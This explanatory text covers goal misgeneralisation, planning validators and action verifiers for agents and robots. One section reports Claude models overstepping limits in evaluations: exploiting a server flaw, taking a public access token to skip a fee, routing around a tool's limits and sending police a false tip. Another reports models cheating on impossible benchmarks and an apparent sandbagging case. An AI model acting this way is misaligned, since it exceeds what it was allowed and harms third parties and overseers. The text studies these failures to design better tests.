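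Barzdukas and colleagues proved that if training changes only the weights wᵢ, every policy that earns less than the highest reward eventually disappears. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with the larger weight increases its lead. So in cases like CoinRun, where reward doesn't favour either of two goals, training may still strengthen whichever one the agent was already more likely to pursue.

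A larger experiment used six labels, A to F, and 20 policies, each of which answered questions that had one of three labels and refused the rest. After reinforcement learning on A, D and F, accuracy on those labels rose to about 60%, while accuracy on B, C and E fell to 0. A developer who tested only new questions from A, D and F would see the improvement but miss the drop.

Holding out whole types of task, not just new questions of the same types, would help. Suppose the developer trains only on A and D and keeps F for testing. Four of the 20 policies answer both A and D, but only one of these also answers F, so the test would probably expose the problem. But a model that passed could still refuse questions labelled B, C and E, so the held-out types should be a random sample of the types the model will be given in use.

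Testing on recent tasks may not be enough either. In a third experiment, the labels were years, and each of three policies refused every question from after its cutoff (2024, 2025 or 2026). Training on questions from 2025 made the model answer those, and then training on questions from 2026 made it answer those too. Accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at 0 throughout. But no policy in the mixture answered questions from 2027, so reweighting the policies couldn't have changed this.

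Barzdukas and colleagues built these failures into their models, so the experiments show that such failures can happen, but not how common they are. The two-policy result held for larger models and when two different sets of questions replaced the two labels. But nobody has shown that ordinary training creates policies as neatly separated as Alice and Bob.

### Limits as well as goals

An agent can pursue the right goal and still break a limit people meant it to respect. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models doing this on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool.

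Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes several cases. In one, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach an online tool it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used the flaw to run commands there. In another, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a statistics project when it took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee.

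In both cases the model was trying to finish the task people had given it, and its actions worked. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of the behaviours in the report were of this kind. Anthropic calls them "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in a different way when it sent the police a false tip. It had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page had a police form for tips about an unsolved homicide, and the model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description and submitted the form. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model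 was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The police still received false information about a real case, although their website marked it as spam.

Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal impact, and it turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations. It also thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures (*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, 2026). But it points out that people give agents vague tasks every day. A developer can't rely on every user to list everything the agent mustn't do.

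The ambiguity in CoinRun can also arise with limits on what an agent may do. If every training task can be finished by a permitted route, the goals "finish the task" and "finish the task within the limits, or else stop" earn the same reward. They lead to different behaviour only when a task has no permitted route. This may not be what happened with Claude, whose training could have rewarded workarounds directly, but such tasks could still be a useful test.

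NIST, the US standards agency, describes a test in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating. A passing score on an ordinary task could come from skill or cheating, but on an impossible task it is evidence of cheating. Some leading language models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

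### Designing situations in which the goals come apart

Suppose a robot has learned to put dirty mugs in the dishwasher. In training, the sink always held only dirty mugs, and there were no other mugs in the room. The robot may have learned to load dirty mugs, any mugs, or anything in the sink.

**The first step is to list the candidate goals.** These are the intended goal and others that would have earned about the same reward in training. The others may involve a location, a colour, a useful intermediate step or the goal of an earlier training stage.

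**2. Build a scene in which each goal leads to a different action.** Here, the developer could put a clean mug in the sink and a dirty one on the table.

| Goal | Clean mug in the sink | Dirty mug on the table |
|---|---|---|
| Load dirty mugs | leaves it | loads it |
| Load whatever is in the sink | loads it | leaves it |
| Load all mugs | loads it | loads it |

A scene with only a dirty mug on the table would be less informative. If the robot left the mug there, its goal might cover only what is in the sink, or the robot might not have seen the mug.

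**3. Testing the skills separately.** Separate tests can show whether the robot can pick up a mug from the table when explicitly told to, and whether it can tell clean mugs from dirty ones. Without these tests, a lack of skill can look like a wrong goal.

**4. Estimate what each goal predicts, including accidents.** This serves the same purpose as the invisible coin. Suppose a robot that wants dirty mugs would load the table mug first in 90% of scenes, and one that wants whatever is in the sink would do so in 30%, by mistake. If the real robot loads the table mug first in 4 of 10 scenes, the odds in favour of the sink goal increase by a factor of

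(0.3/0.9)⁴ × (0.7/0.1)⁶ ≈ 1,450.

Even a developer who initially thought the intended goal 20 times as likely as the sink goal should now think the sink goal about 73 times as likely as the intended one. Langosco and colleagues propose inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour in this way. The calculation assumes that the scenes are independent and compares only the listed goals, so the developer should also vary the mugs, their positions and the lighting.

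**5. Tasks with no permitted solution can test whether the agent respects limits.** For example, a tester could lock the dishwasher, leave the key in a drawer marked "private", and give the robot a way to report that it can't finish. One version of the instructions would forbid opening the drawer, and another wouldn't mention it. The first shows whether the robot obeys a stated limit, and the second whether it respects one that most people would take for granted.

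**6. Ruling out confusion.** In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya describe an arithmetic test given to the language model DeepSeek R1. A file stated that if R1 scored above 50%, it would not be deployed and would have some of its knowledge removed. R1 could score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. This looked like self-protection, but R1's written reasoning suggested that it had interpreted the user's instructions as calling for a low score. When Gerson and Aditya clarified the instructions but kept the consequences, the rate of low scores fell to between 4% and 7%, close to the rate when R1 had a reason to do well.

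They also advise against unrealistic scenes and scenes that suggest the bad action or supply an excuse for it. In one of their tests, a guessing game revealed where the answer was stored, and some models read the file. The models may have thought that reading it was part of the puzzle. A robot could similarly think it was meant to use a key left in plain view next to a locked dishwasher.

**7. Retraining and testing again with different scenes.** If the robot has learned the wrong goal, developers can add training scenes in which the right and wrong goals lead to different actions, as Langosco and colleagues did with the moved coins. The next test should use other kinds of scene that also distinguish the goals, such as a dirty mug on a bookshelf or a clean plate in the sink, because a robot that has practised with dirty mugs on the table may have learned only to clear the sink and the table.

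## Checking whether a plan can be carried out

An agent that has learned the right goal can still propose a plan it can't carry out. For example, a robot might plan to open the fridge while its only gripper is holding the milk. If someone has written down what every action requires and what it changes, a short program can find such mistakes before the agent acts. Most agents that learn from images have no such description, so their developers have to rely on learned estimates of whether a plan can be carried out.

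### An exact check

Researchers usually write the description in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A state is a set of facts, such as "the hand is empty". Each action a has preconditions pre(a), which are the facts that must hold before it. Its effects are the facts it makes true, add(a), and the facts it makes false, del(a). The action is possible in state S only if S contains all of pre(a). The next state is then

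(S without del(a)) together with add(a).

A plan is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and the final state contains every fact in the goal.

The usual example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. In a problem from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a yellow block sits on an orange one, a red block sits on a blue one, and the goal is to have orange on red. A plan might start with the wrong stack.

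| Step | Preconditions | Do they hold? | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack red from blue | red is on blue and clear, hand is empty | yes | hand holds red, blue is clear |
| 2. Put down red | hand holds red | yes | red is on the table and clear, hand is empty |
| 3. Pick up orange | orange is on the table and clear, hand is empty | no, yellow is still on orange | none |
| 4. Stack orange on red | hand holds orange, red is clear | not checked | none |

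A validator stops at step 3 and reports that orange isn't clear. If the plan moves yellow to the table instead of red, all four steps work.

The standard validator is VAL. As *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) describes, VAL tries the actions in order and then compares the final state with the goal. It would also reject a plan with only steps 1 and 2, which are both possible but don't put orange on red. VAL therefore tests whether a plan is effective as well as feasible, as long as the actions always have their listed effects. It doesn't require a plan to be short. GPT-4's plan for this problem was valid even though it moved both yellow and red out of the way, which took six steps instead of four.

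### Plans written by language models

Early language models seldom produced valid plans. On 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 34.3% and its predecessor InstructGPT-3 solved 6.8%. GPT-4 was also poor at checking plans, and was right 58.6% of the time when it had to judge whether a plan was valid and name a fault if there was one.

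PlanBench also contains copies of its problems in which unrelated words or random strings replace the names of blocks and actions. A classical planner, which searches through possible states, treats the copies like the originals, but language models found them much harder. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported that the best of the earlier models solved 62.6% of the original problems, but none solved even 5% of the renamed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% of the originals, 52.8% of those with unrelated words and 37.3% of those with random strings. It solved only 23.6% of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. When the researchers made a problem impossible, o1-preview still gave a full plan 54% of the time.

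These results are now out of date. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They have since updated the study with newer models. The language models had one attempt at each task and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The table shows how many tasks each system solved.

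| System | Meaningful names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Renaming hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro little, but not because it recognised famous puzzles under their new names. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised them in four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban, and never in the other four. After renaming, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group of four domains.

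Names still matter for weaker models. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave the older open model Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems several times, replacing more of the action and fact names each time. The model solved 27 problems with the original names and 16 when all the names had been replaced. The possible moves and shortest solutions never changed, so the names must have caused the drop. A developer who uses such a model in a warehouse should call an action "lift pallet" rather than "OP_417".

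Even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on almost a third of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks. Its successors probably fail less often, but nobody can tell from a high average success rate whether a particular plan is valid.

### Letting a model propose and a checker reject

A developer can have a language model write plans and use a validator to accept or reject them. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposed this design, called LLM-Modulo. The model suggests a plan, external critics check it, and any problems they find go into the model's next prompt. This repeats until a plan passes or the system reaches a set limit.

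If the checker is correct, every accepted plan is valid, however unreliable the model. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) points out that whether the loop finds a plan depends on the model. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of being valid, the chance that at least one of four attempts was valid would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Cheap models can do well with repeated attempts. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), the small model GPT-4o-mini reached 97% in one domain with up to 50 rounds, at a total cost of $2.48.

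Attempts are seldom independent, however, because a model may keep making the same mistake. The checker's feedback therefore matters a great deal. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 50 small text adventures, with up to four attempts at each. In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the game rejected the second command. After seeing a list of the commands possible at that point, the model replaced "open chest" with "examine chest", took the spork and won.

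| Feedback after a rejected plan | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| General error message | 14 | 8 |
| Which command failed | 18 | 9 |
| Which command failed, and up to 12 possible ones | 36 | 29 |

On a subset of 15 games, the model won no more games with eight attempts than with four when it was given only the general message. The models were small and the games could be won in two steps, so larger models may benefit less from the list. The list also gives the model part of the answer, and a checker can produce such a list only if it can work out what is possible.

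Here the game itself was the checker, and it was restarted for each attempt. A real kitchen can't be restarted like this, so a robot's checker has to rely on a description of the kitchen.

### When the description is wrong

VAL checks a plan against a description of the world, so it can accept a plan that fails in practice if the description is inaccurate. Suppose the description of the blocks leaves out the yellow one. VAL would then accept the two-step plan "Pick up orange, stack it on red", but on the real table the hand will knock yellow over or lift it along with orange.

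Such errors matter more now that language models often write the descriptions. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini turn ordinary text into PDDL problems. A problem passed if it used the domain's terms correctly, a planner could solve it, VAL accepted the solution, and the same model, prompted separately as a critic, judged that the problem matched the text. Yet problems that passed often differed from the reference version in their starting facts or goals. The same pattern appeared with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Some differences may be harmless, since a task can be written correctly in more than one way, but passing the checks didn't establish that the description was faithful to the text.

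The rules for actions can be wrong too. In *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025), the model o3-mini sometimes left out the precondition that a robot must be holding an object before it can put it somewhere. It also described a cabinet as containing a wine bottle when nobody had seen one there. Planners found plans that were valid under these descriptions but failed in the simulator. A planner can also miss good plans if the description includes an unnecessary precondition.

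Asking a language model to look for such errors has not been reliable. In *Text2World* (2025), a model that had to tell correct descriptions from faulty ones was right 55% of the time, close to chance. Testing the description on plans known to work and plans known to fail is better. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, gave models faulty descriptions to repair using such plans. The best model repaired far more accurately than an older symbolic method, but its repaired descriptions passed only 82% of the tests on average, and 6% in one domain. Developers should therefore rerun the tests after every repair. They also need varied tests, because a missing precondition goes undetected until a test plan violates it.

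Even when the description is correct, VAL can't check requirements that nobody wrote into it. If the goal is only "the table is clear", VAL will accept a plan that puts the child's homework in the bin.

### Impossible states in learned models

The LatPlan system learns its own description of actions from pairs of images taken before and after an action. A neural network turns each image into a list of yes-or-no values, and LatPlan learns which values each action requires and changes. An ordinary planner then searches for a plan, and the network turns the planned states back into images. Every step obeys the learned rules, but those rules may be wrong, so a plan can include impossible states. *Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning* (Takata and Fukunaga, 2023) shows a plan for a sliding-tile puzzle with the digits 0 to 8 in which one image has two zeros and a smudge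 that could be a 2, 3 or 6.

The real puzzle never allows more than four moves, while the learned version allowed about 125 in some states. Many of the false moves are shortcuts, so a planner that looks for short plans is likely to use them. In a Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the standard planner's shortest plans averaged 6.45 steps, although no real solution has fewer than 7. The search favours errors in the learned rules, much as choosing the action with the highest estimated value favours actions whose values are overestimated.

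Takata and Fukunaga changed the search instead of the learned rules. Their planner favours states with high "plausibility", by which they mean only that the state is likely to be possible. Sliding a tile moves pixels around without creating or destroying any, so every real state should have about the same number of pixels at each brightness. The planner turns each state into an image, counts the pixels in ten bands of brightness and compares the counts with those of the goal image:

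difference = Σ (goal count − state count)² / goal count.

In a simplified example with two bands, the goal image has 800 dark pixels and 200 light ones. Rearranging the tiles doesn't change these counts, so the difference is 0. If a false extra digit turns 30 dark pixels light, the difference is 900/800 + 900/200, or about 5.6, so the planner will tend to avoid that state.

The table shows how many plans out of 20 were valid, with ranges for different versions of the search.

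| Puzzle | Standard search | Search by plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding digits, 3 by 3 | 0–9 | 20 |
| Towers of Hanoi, 4 disks | 0–2 | 15–20 |
| Sliding picture, 4 by 4 | 14–15 | 20 |

With better training settings, the standard search also found 20 valid plans for the digits. But developers can't identify the best settings unless they can already tell valid plans from invalid ones, which they can't do here.

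The method is slow because the planner has to produce an image for every state it considers. The picture puzzle took more than eight hours on average. Some versions of the search also found needlessly long plans, averaging 30 steps for the digits when 7 would have been enough. Counting pixels works only when actions leave the counts unchanged. It fails in the game LightsOut, where each move switches lights on or off, and it would fail in a kitchen if someone opened the fridge. It also can't detect two tiles that have illegally swapped places.

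### Unreachable subgoals

Some agents plan by imagining useful states and then working towards them. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) studies how this goes wrong in a small game. The player crosses a grid with pools of lava, collects a sword and a shield, and then fights a monster. The player can't drop either item.

An imagined subgoal can be a state that can never occur, such as a grid with no player in it, or a normal state that the player can no longer reach. For example, a player who has picked up the sword can never get back to a state without it. Looking at the imagined state alone won't reveal that it is unreachable.

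In one agent, about 3% of the imagined subgoals were impossible and another 5% were out of reach. If an agent with these error rates planned chains of five subgoals, and the errors were independent, about 34% of the chains would contain at least one subgoal it could not reach.

Zhao and colleagues added a network that estimates D(s, g), the number of steps the agent will need to get from state s to subgoal g. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, training pushes the estimate towards

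D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g).

The number of steps D(s′, g) is 0 if state s′ satisfies subgoal g, and infinite if the episode has ended without reaching it. The network gives a probability for each number of steps up to 15, and the remaining probability covers everything longer. Adding the probabilities for 1 to 10 steps gives the chance of reaching the subgoal within 10 steps. The agent can keep a subgoal with a 0.85 chance and reject one with a 0.01 chance. The estimate depends on the agent's own policy, so another agent might be able to reach a subgoal that this one rejects.

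The network must also train on subgoals that the agent can't reach. A common way to create training examples is to take a state the agent reached later in an episode and treat it as the subgoal. The agent reaches the subgoal in every such example, so the network doesn't learn to predict that a subgoal will never be reached. Zhao and colleagues took half of their subgoals from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from subgoals the agent imagined. If the player took the sword first in one episode and the shield first in another, the network can learn that a player with only the sword will never later have only the shield.

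Agents with this network chose fewer unreachable subgoals and did better in new layouts, including ones with more lava than in training. The main tests used small grids, where the researchers could calculate the true answers. The network can make mistakes in unfamiliar places, and it can't distinguish a subgoal 40 steps away from an unreachable one, because both fall into its last category.

### Chains of skills

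A robot may have separate skills for picking, placing, pulling and pushing, each with a learned estimate of how likely a given movement is to succeed. In *STAP* (Agia, Migimatsu and colleagues, 2022), a robot has to use a hook to pull a distant block closer, then pick up the block. A grip that is good for lifting the hook may leave too little of it free to reach the block, so the robot has to choose each movement with the later ones in mind.

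Agia and colleagues choose the movements that maximise the product of the estimates,

Q₁(s₁, a₁) × Q₂(s₂, a₂) × … × Q_H(s_H, a_H),

where Q is the estimated chance that a skill succeeds with movement a in state s. A learned model predicts the state after each movement. They multiply because a single failure ruins the whole task. Suppose one plan has nine skills with an estimate of 1 and one with an estimate of 0, while another has ten skills at 0.9. Both sets of estimates add up to 9. But the first product is 0, and the second is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

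Multiplying the estimates assumes that, given the states and movements, the skills succeed or fail independently. Anything that affects several skills must therefore be part of the state. Suppose the gripper's motor is broken on one day in ten, and all ten skills fail on those days and succeed on all others. Each skill works 90% of the time and the product is again 0.35, but the robot completes the chain on 90% of days. If the state included the motor's condition, the estimates would all be 0 or all be 1, and the product would be correct.

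Small errors also accumulate. If a plan uses ten skills that each succeed 90% of the time but are estimated to succeed 95% of the time, the plan's predicted success rate is 60% instead of 35%.

Errors can be much larger in unfamiliar states. Each skill is trained separately, so the pulling skill's training may not have included a hook held by the wrong end. Its estimated chance of success could be 0.9 when the true chance is 0.1. The planner compares many candidate plans and picks the one with the highest product, so it is likely to choose a plan with an overestimate like this. Agia and colleagues therefore also estimate how uncertain each Q is, based on the situations the skill was trained on, and discard the candidate plans with the most uncertain estimates.

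In a simulated comparison on two of the simpler tasks, plans chosen by the product succeeded nearly as often as plans that the researchers chose by running every candidate in the simulator, and choosing them took about a ten-thousandth of the time. The filter for uncertainty made a large difference in a packing task where some objects were stacked, tipped over or behind the robot, arrangements that were absent from the skills' training. In the hook task, the robot succeeded 97% of the time without the filter and slightly less often with it, presumably because the filter discarded some good plans.

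## Scoring candidate actions with learned verifiers and predicted outcomes

A robot may be able to carry out a movement that brings it no closer to its goal, such as closing the gripper just beside a cup. To reduce such mistakes, a developer can let the policy propose several movements and pick the most promising one before the robot moves:

1. Sample N candidate actions from the policy for the present situation. They differ because the policy chooses partly at random.
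2. Score each candidate with a verifier.
3. Execute the candidate with the highest score, which is often a chunk lasting about a second.
4. Observe the result and return to step 1.

The policy itself doesn't change, so this also works for policies that the developer can't retrain. But sampling achieves nothing without a good verifier. Suppose each candidate is good with probability p, independently of the others. Liu, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *RoboVerify*, write the chance that the robot executes a good one as

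σ · (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ),

where σ is the chance that the verifier picks a good candidate if there is one. With p = 0.6 and five candidates, there is a 99% chance that at least one is good. A random pick is still good only 60% of the time, while a verifier with σ = 0.9 raises this to 89%. If a task needs ten good decisions in a row, the robot succeeds 0.6% of the time with random picks and 31% of the time with the verifier. In practice the gain is smaller, since candidates from one policy, like repeated plans from one language model, tend to share mistakes.

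### Learning from comparisons

*RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier without human ratings of actions. The researchers took moments from more than 40,000 recorded runs of a robot arm and had a policy propose several actions for each. They then compared these actions in pairs and labelled the one closer to the recorded action as better, measuring distance as the root mean square error over the parts of the command. This produced 20 million comparisons.

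A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters then learned to give the winner W a higher score R than the loser L. Training raises the probability

1 / (1 + exp(R(L) − R(W))),

which is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if the winner's score is one point higher. An extra term encourages the difference in scores to match the difference in error, so that a clearly worse action gets a clearly lower score.

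When the robot is in use, RoboMonkey samples a few actions from the policy and fits a normal distribution to their movements. It decides by majority vote whether the gripper should be open or closed. It then draws more candidates from the distribution, which takes less compute than running the policy again, and the verifier chooses among them. This works less well when there are two good routes. If half of the samples pass a bottle on the left and half on the right, the distribution is centred on the bottle.

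Paired with the OpenVLA policy, RoboMonkey succeeded in 47.5% of attempts at four simulated tasks, 9 percentage points more than OpenVLA alone. On a real robot arm with unfamiliar objects and instructions, the gain was 25 percentage points, although each method had only 40 attempts.

Kwok and colleagues also calculated the benefit of a perfect verifier, which always picks the candidate closest to the recorded action. It would reduce OpenVLA's error by 59% given 10,000 candidates, and would beat OpenVLA's usual choice even when picking from just over 100 random actions. It can do this only because it has access to the recorded action, so the calculation reveals little about how well a learned verifier will do.

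The comparisons train the verifier to favour actions that resemble the recorded ones, whether or not they work. Suppose a demonstrator lifted a mug by its handle. One candidate action reaches for the handle but closes the gripper 2 centimetres short and misses. Another grips the rim firmly, 8 centimetres away. The comparison favours the miss because it is closer to what the demonstrator did.

Closeness can still be a useful guide when the recorded behaviour suits the present situation and the policy is weak. In *Verify, Act, Distill*, Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto (2026) trained a verifier in this way for a small, deliberately undertrained VLA policy. On LIBERO, whose tests closely repeat its demonstrations, the policy's success rate rose from 54.1% with one candidate to 76.4% with an average of eight candidates, weighted towards those with higher scores.

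They then trained the policy on the averaged actions from its successful runs, using ten attempts per task. Afterwards, it succeeded 70.6% of the time with one candidate and no verifier, compared with 63.7% for a version that learned from its own successes without a verifier. The policy can therefore gain much of the benefit of selection through training, without scoring candidates at every step. For a policy with twice as much initial training, the same procedure raised success with one candidate only from 83.2% to 86.2%.

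### Where the verdict comes from

Developers can also get verdicts from people, from written rules or from the policy itself. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares about 150 verifiers for robots on availability and credibility. Availability covers how few resources a verdict takes, how early it arrives and how often one can ask for it. Credibility is how well a high score indicates success at the task.

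| Source of the verdict | Example | Availability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | RoboArena, where people compare runs without knowing which policy produced them | low, since each verdict takes someone's time | high, although people can disagree |
| Written rules | LIBERO's success check, which tests whether objects are where the goal requires | high in a simulator, lower where cameras have to locate the objects | high if the rule and the locations are right |
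| A trained model | RoboMonkey | high | depends on how well the model copes with new situations |
| The policy's own signals | MG-Select, which favours the action whose probability changes most when some inputs are hidden | highest | lowest, because the signal describes the policy and not the task |

Wan and colleagues conclude that the more readily available a check is, the less credible it is. Rule-based checks in simulators are an exception because they are both readily available and credible. Symbolic validators such as VAL also rely on written rules. But a robot in a real kitchen seldom has the exact information that rule-based checks require, so developers turn to learned verifiers, whose errors are harder to predict.

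How much error a developer can accept depends on how the verifier is used. The survey treats ranking as relatively tolerant of error because the policy produces its candidates without access to the score. This seems right for a handful of candidates but less so for hundreds, because choosing the highest score tends to select actions the verifier overrates, a problem that also occurs in offline reinforcement learning. Suppose the verifier mistakenly gives a top score to 1% of bad actions. If all the candidates are bad, the chance that at least one gets a top score is about 4% with four candidates and 63% with a hundred.

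Training a policy to maximise the score searches more intensively for such mistakes. Wan and colleagues suggest using verifiers that the policy never trained against to score it before and after training. If the training verifier's score rises by 20 points and the other verifiers' scores rise by 5, they confirm only a quarter of the apparent gain. Wan and colleagues also recommend reporting wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected actions separately, since a single accuracy figure doesn't show which mistake is more common.

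A high effectiveness score also doesn't show that an action is intended. According to the survey, benchmarks that check safety separately from success consistently show that policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

### Pictures of what would happen

World action models seem to offer a more direct test of an action's effectiveness. They generate each action together with a visual prediction of its outcome, so a verifier can judge the predicted result instead of the movement. *Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with Cosmos Policy, a 2-billion-parameter world action model, in RoboCasa's simulated kitchens.

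The model predicts 32 actions at a time, executes the first 16 and then predicts again. The researchers ran it three times on each of four tasks, recorded the first four decision states from each run, and sampled 16 candidates in each of these 48 states. They restored the simulator to the same state for every candidate and executed its 16 actions. The same policy then continued until it succeeded or ran out of time. This gave 768 outcomes, which they could use to calculate how much always choosing the best candidate would help.

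| Outcomes of the 16 candidates | States | Success with a random choice | Success with a perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed | 32 | 100% | 100% |
| Some succeed | 6 | 17.7% | 100% |
| All fail | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 48 | 68.9% | 79.2% |

In 42 of the 48 states, the choice did not affect the final outcome. The whole 10-point advantage of a perfect choice came from the other six. Four of these were in a single run in which the robot had to turn off a stove. Without that run the advantage shrinks to 4 points, so its exact size is uncertain.

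Yuan and colleagues then used three scores to choose among these candidates. The first was Cosmos Policy's own estimate of future reward, which it produces along with each action. The second was the similarity between the predicted image and the present one. The third was a vision-language model's judgement of whether the predicted image showed progress. Choosing by estimated reward or by progress gave a successful candidate in 32 of the 48 states, and choosing by image similarity did so in 33. All three results were slightly below the average for a random choice. In the six states where the choice affected success, image similarity led to a successful candidate once and the other two scores never did. Random choice would find about one, so these results don't show that the scores are worse than chance.

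In separate closed-loop runs, the robot used a single score throughout each task to choose among four candidate actions at every decision. The runs covered 24 tasks and 17 scores. Without selection, the robot succeeded 65.9% of the time. With the best score, the model's estimate of future reward, it succeeded 66.8% of the time. The uncertainty in this difference runs from about −1.5 to +3.2 points, so a moderate benefit remains possible. A score for physical realism did worst, at 64.3%, though this could also be due to chance.

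Two of the scores were ratings from a vision-language model. One of these judges gave all four candidates the same rating in 60.4% of decisions, and the other did so in 79.1%. In those cases, the robot executed the first candidate, as it would have without a judge. Some of these ties may be technical failures, because the software could record a zero when it failed to read the model's answer.

The predicted image shows the scene after all 32 actions, but the robot in these tests executed only 16 before choosing again. The researchers therefore ran another test in which it executed all 32, using 64 new states from early, middle and late parts of runs, again with 16 candidates each. Random choice succeeded 50.2% of the time, choosing by the best score 51.6% and a perfect choice 59.4%. Choosing by the best score therefore gained only about 15% of the possible improvement over random choice,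 and nearly all of that gain disappeared when the researchers broke a tie at random.

### Three conditions for selection to help

Yuan and colleagues explain these results with three conditions: the candidates must differ in outcome, the predictions must show that difference, and the score must reflect it.

A verifier can help a robot pick up a mug only if some of the candidate actions would grip the handle securely and others would miss it. Candidates can look very different and still all succeed or all fail. When Yuan and colleagues chose sets of four candidates with movements as different as possible, the measured spread was about a third larger than in ordinary sets of four. A perfect choice from these sets still succeeded in 72.9% of states, the same as for ordinary sets.

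One candidate action may grip the handle while another closes a few millimetres short of it. If the predicted images are blurry, they may look the same for both actions, and then even a careful judge can't use them to tell which action is better. In a sample of 194 decisions with Cosmos Policy, the predicted images for different candidates differed by only 0.6% per pixel on average. The images could still have contained the necessary information, since a gap between gripper and handle may cover only a few pixels.

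A clear prediction is of no use if the score measures something other than success at the task. For example, scoring a predicted image by its similarity to the present one favours actions that change little, so a robot that leaves the mug on the table could get the highest score.

The experiments show directly that the first condition failed in most of the 48 states. They can't show whether the predictions or the scores were at fault in the rest, because the researchers had no images of what each candidate actually led to. To find out, a developer needs to save the predicted and real images of the same moment for each candidate. If a judge fails on the predicted images but succeeds on the real ones, the predictions are the problem.

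Before building a better verifier, it is worth measuring how much it could achieve. With a simulator that can return to a saved state, the developer can try every candidate and calculate

share recovered = (chosen − random) / (perfect − random).

If the perfect choice is hardly better than a random one, the developer needs a policy with better candidates, not a better verifier.

### Realistic videos of actions that fail

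A realistic video can still show a failure. For example, a sharp, physically correct video of a mug slipping out of the gripper should get a high score for realism. A realistic video also doesn't guarantee that the robot's action will produce the events it shows. A world action model generates the action and the video together, but they may not match.

*Seeing Through the Illusion* (Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of predicted videos that don't match the real outcome. In one, the video shows a banana staying next to the gripper, but the real movement pushed it away. In the other, a pot of yogurt moves a long way in the video but hardly at all in reality. Judges can also be less reliable on generated video. Wan and colleagues describe a test in which a verifier's accuracy on a world model's videos differed by eight points from its accuracy on recordings of the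 same tasks. The researchers who ran the test attribute the difference to flaws in the generated videos.

Their selection method, WISE, checks whether each action fits its own predicted video. It uses an inverse dynamics model, a network that looks at successive images and works out which movement the robot made between them. The researchers trained one such network for each type of robot on recorded demonstrations. For each candidate, WISE applies the network to the predicted video and compares the recovered movement with the proposed action. If L is the average difference, measured in standard deviations of the movements in the training data, the score for the movement is

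exp(−L).

The score is 1 if the two match exactly, 0.90 if they differ by 0.1, and 0.37 if they differ by 1. WISE averages this score with the share of time steps at which the gripper is in the same state, open or closed, in both the video and the action.

It then adds one score for commands that stay within the robot's limits and move it smoothly, and another from Robometer, a model trained to estimate progress, which rates the last image of the predicted video. The robot executes the candidate with the highest total.

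The tests of WISE used four candidates per decision. In RoboLab, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, WISE raised the success rate of the world action model Cosmos 3 Edge from 6% to 24% (from 3 to 12 successes in 50 episodes). On LIBERO, it raised DreamZero's success rate from 75.1% to 78.3%, over 2,000 episodes for each method.

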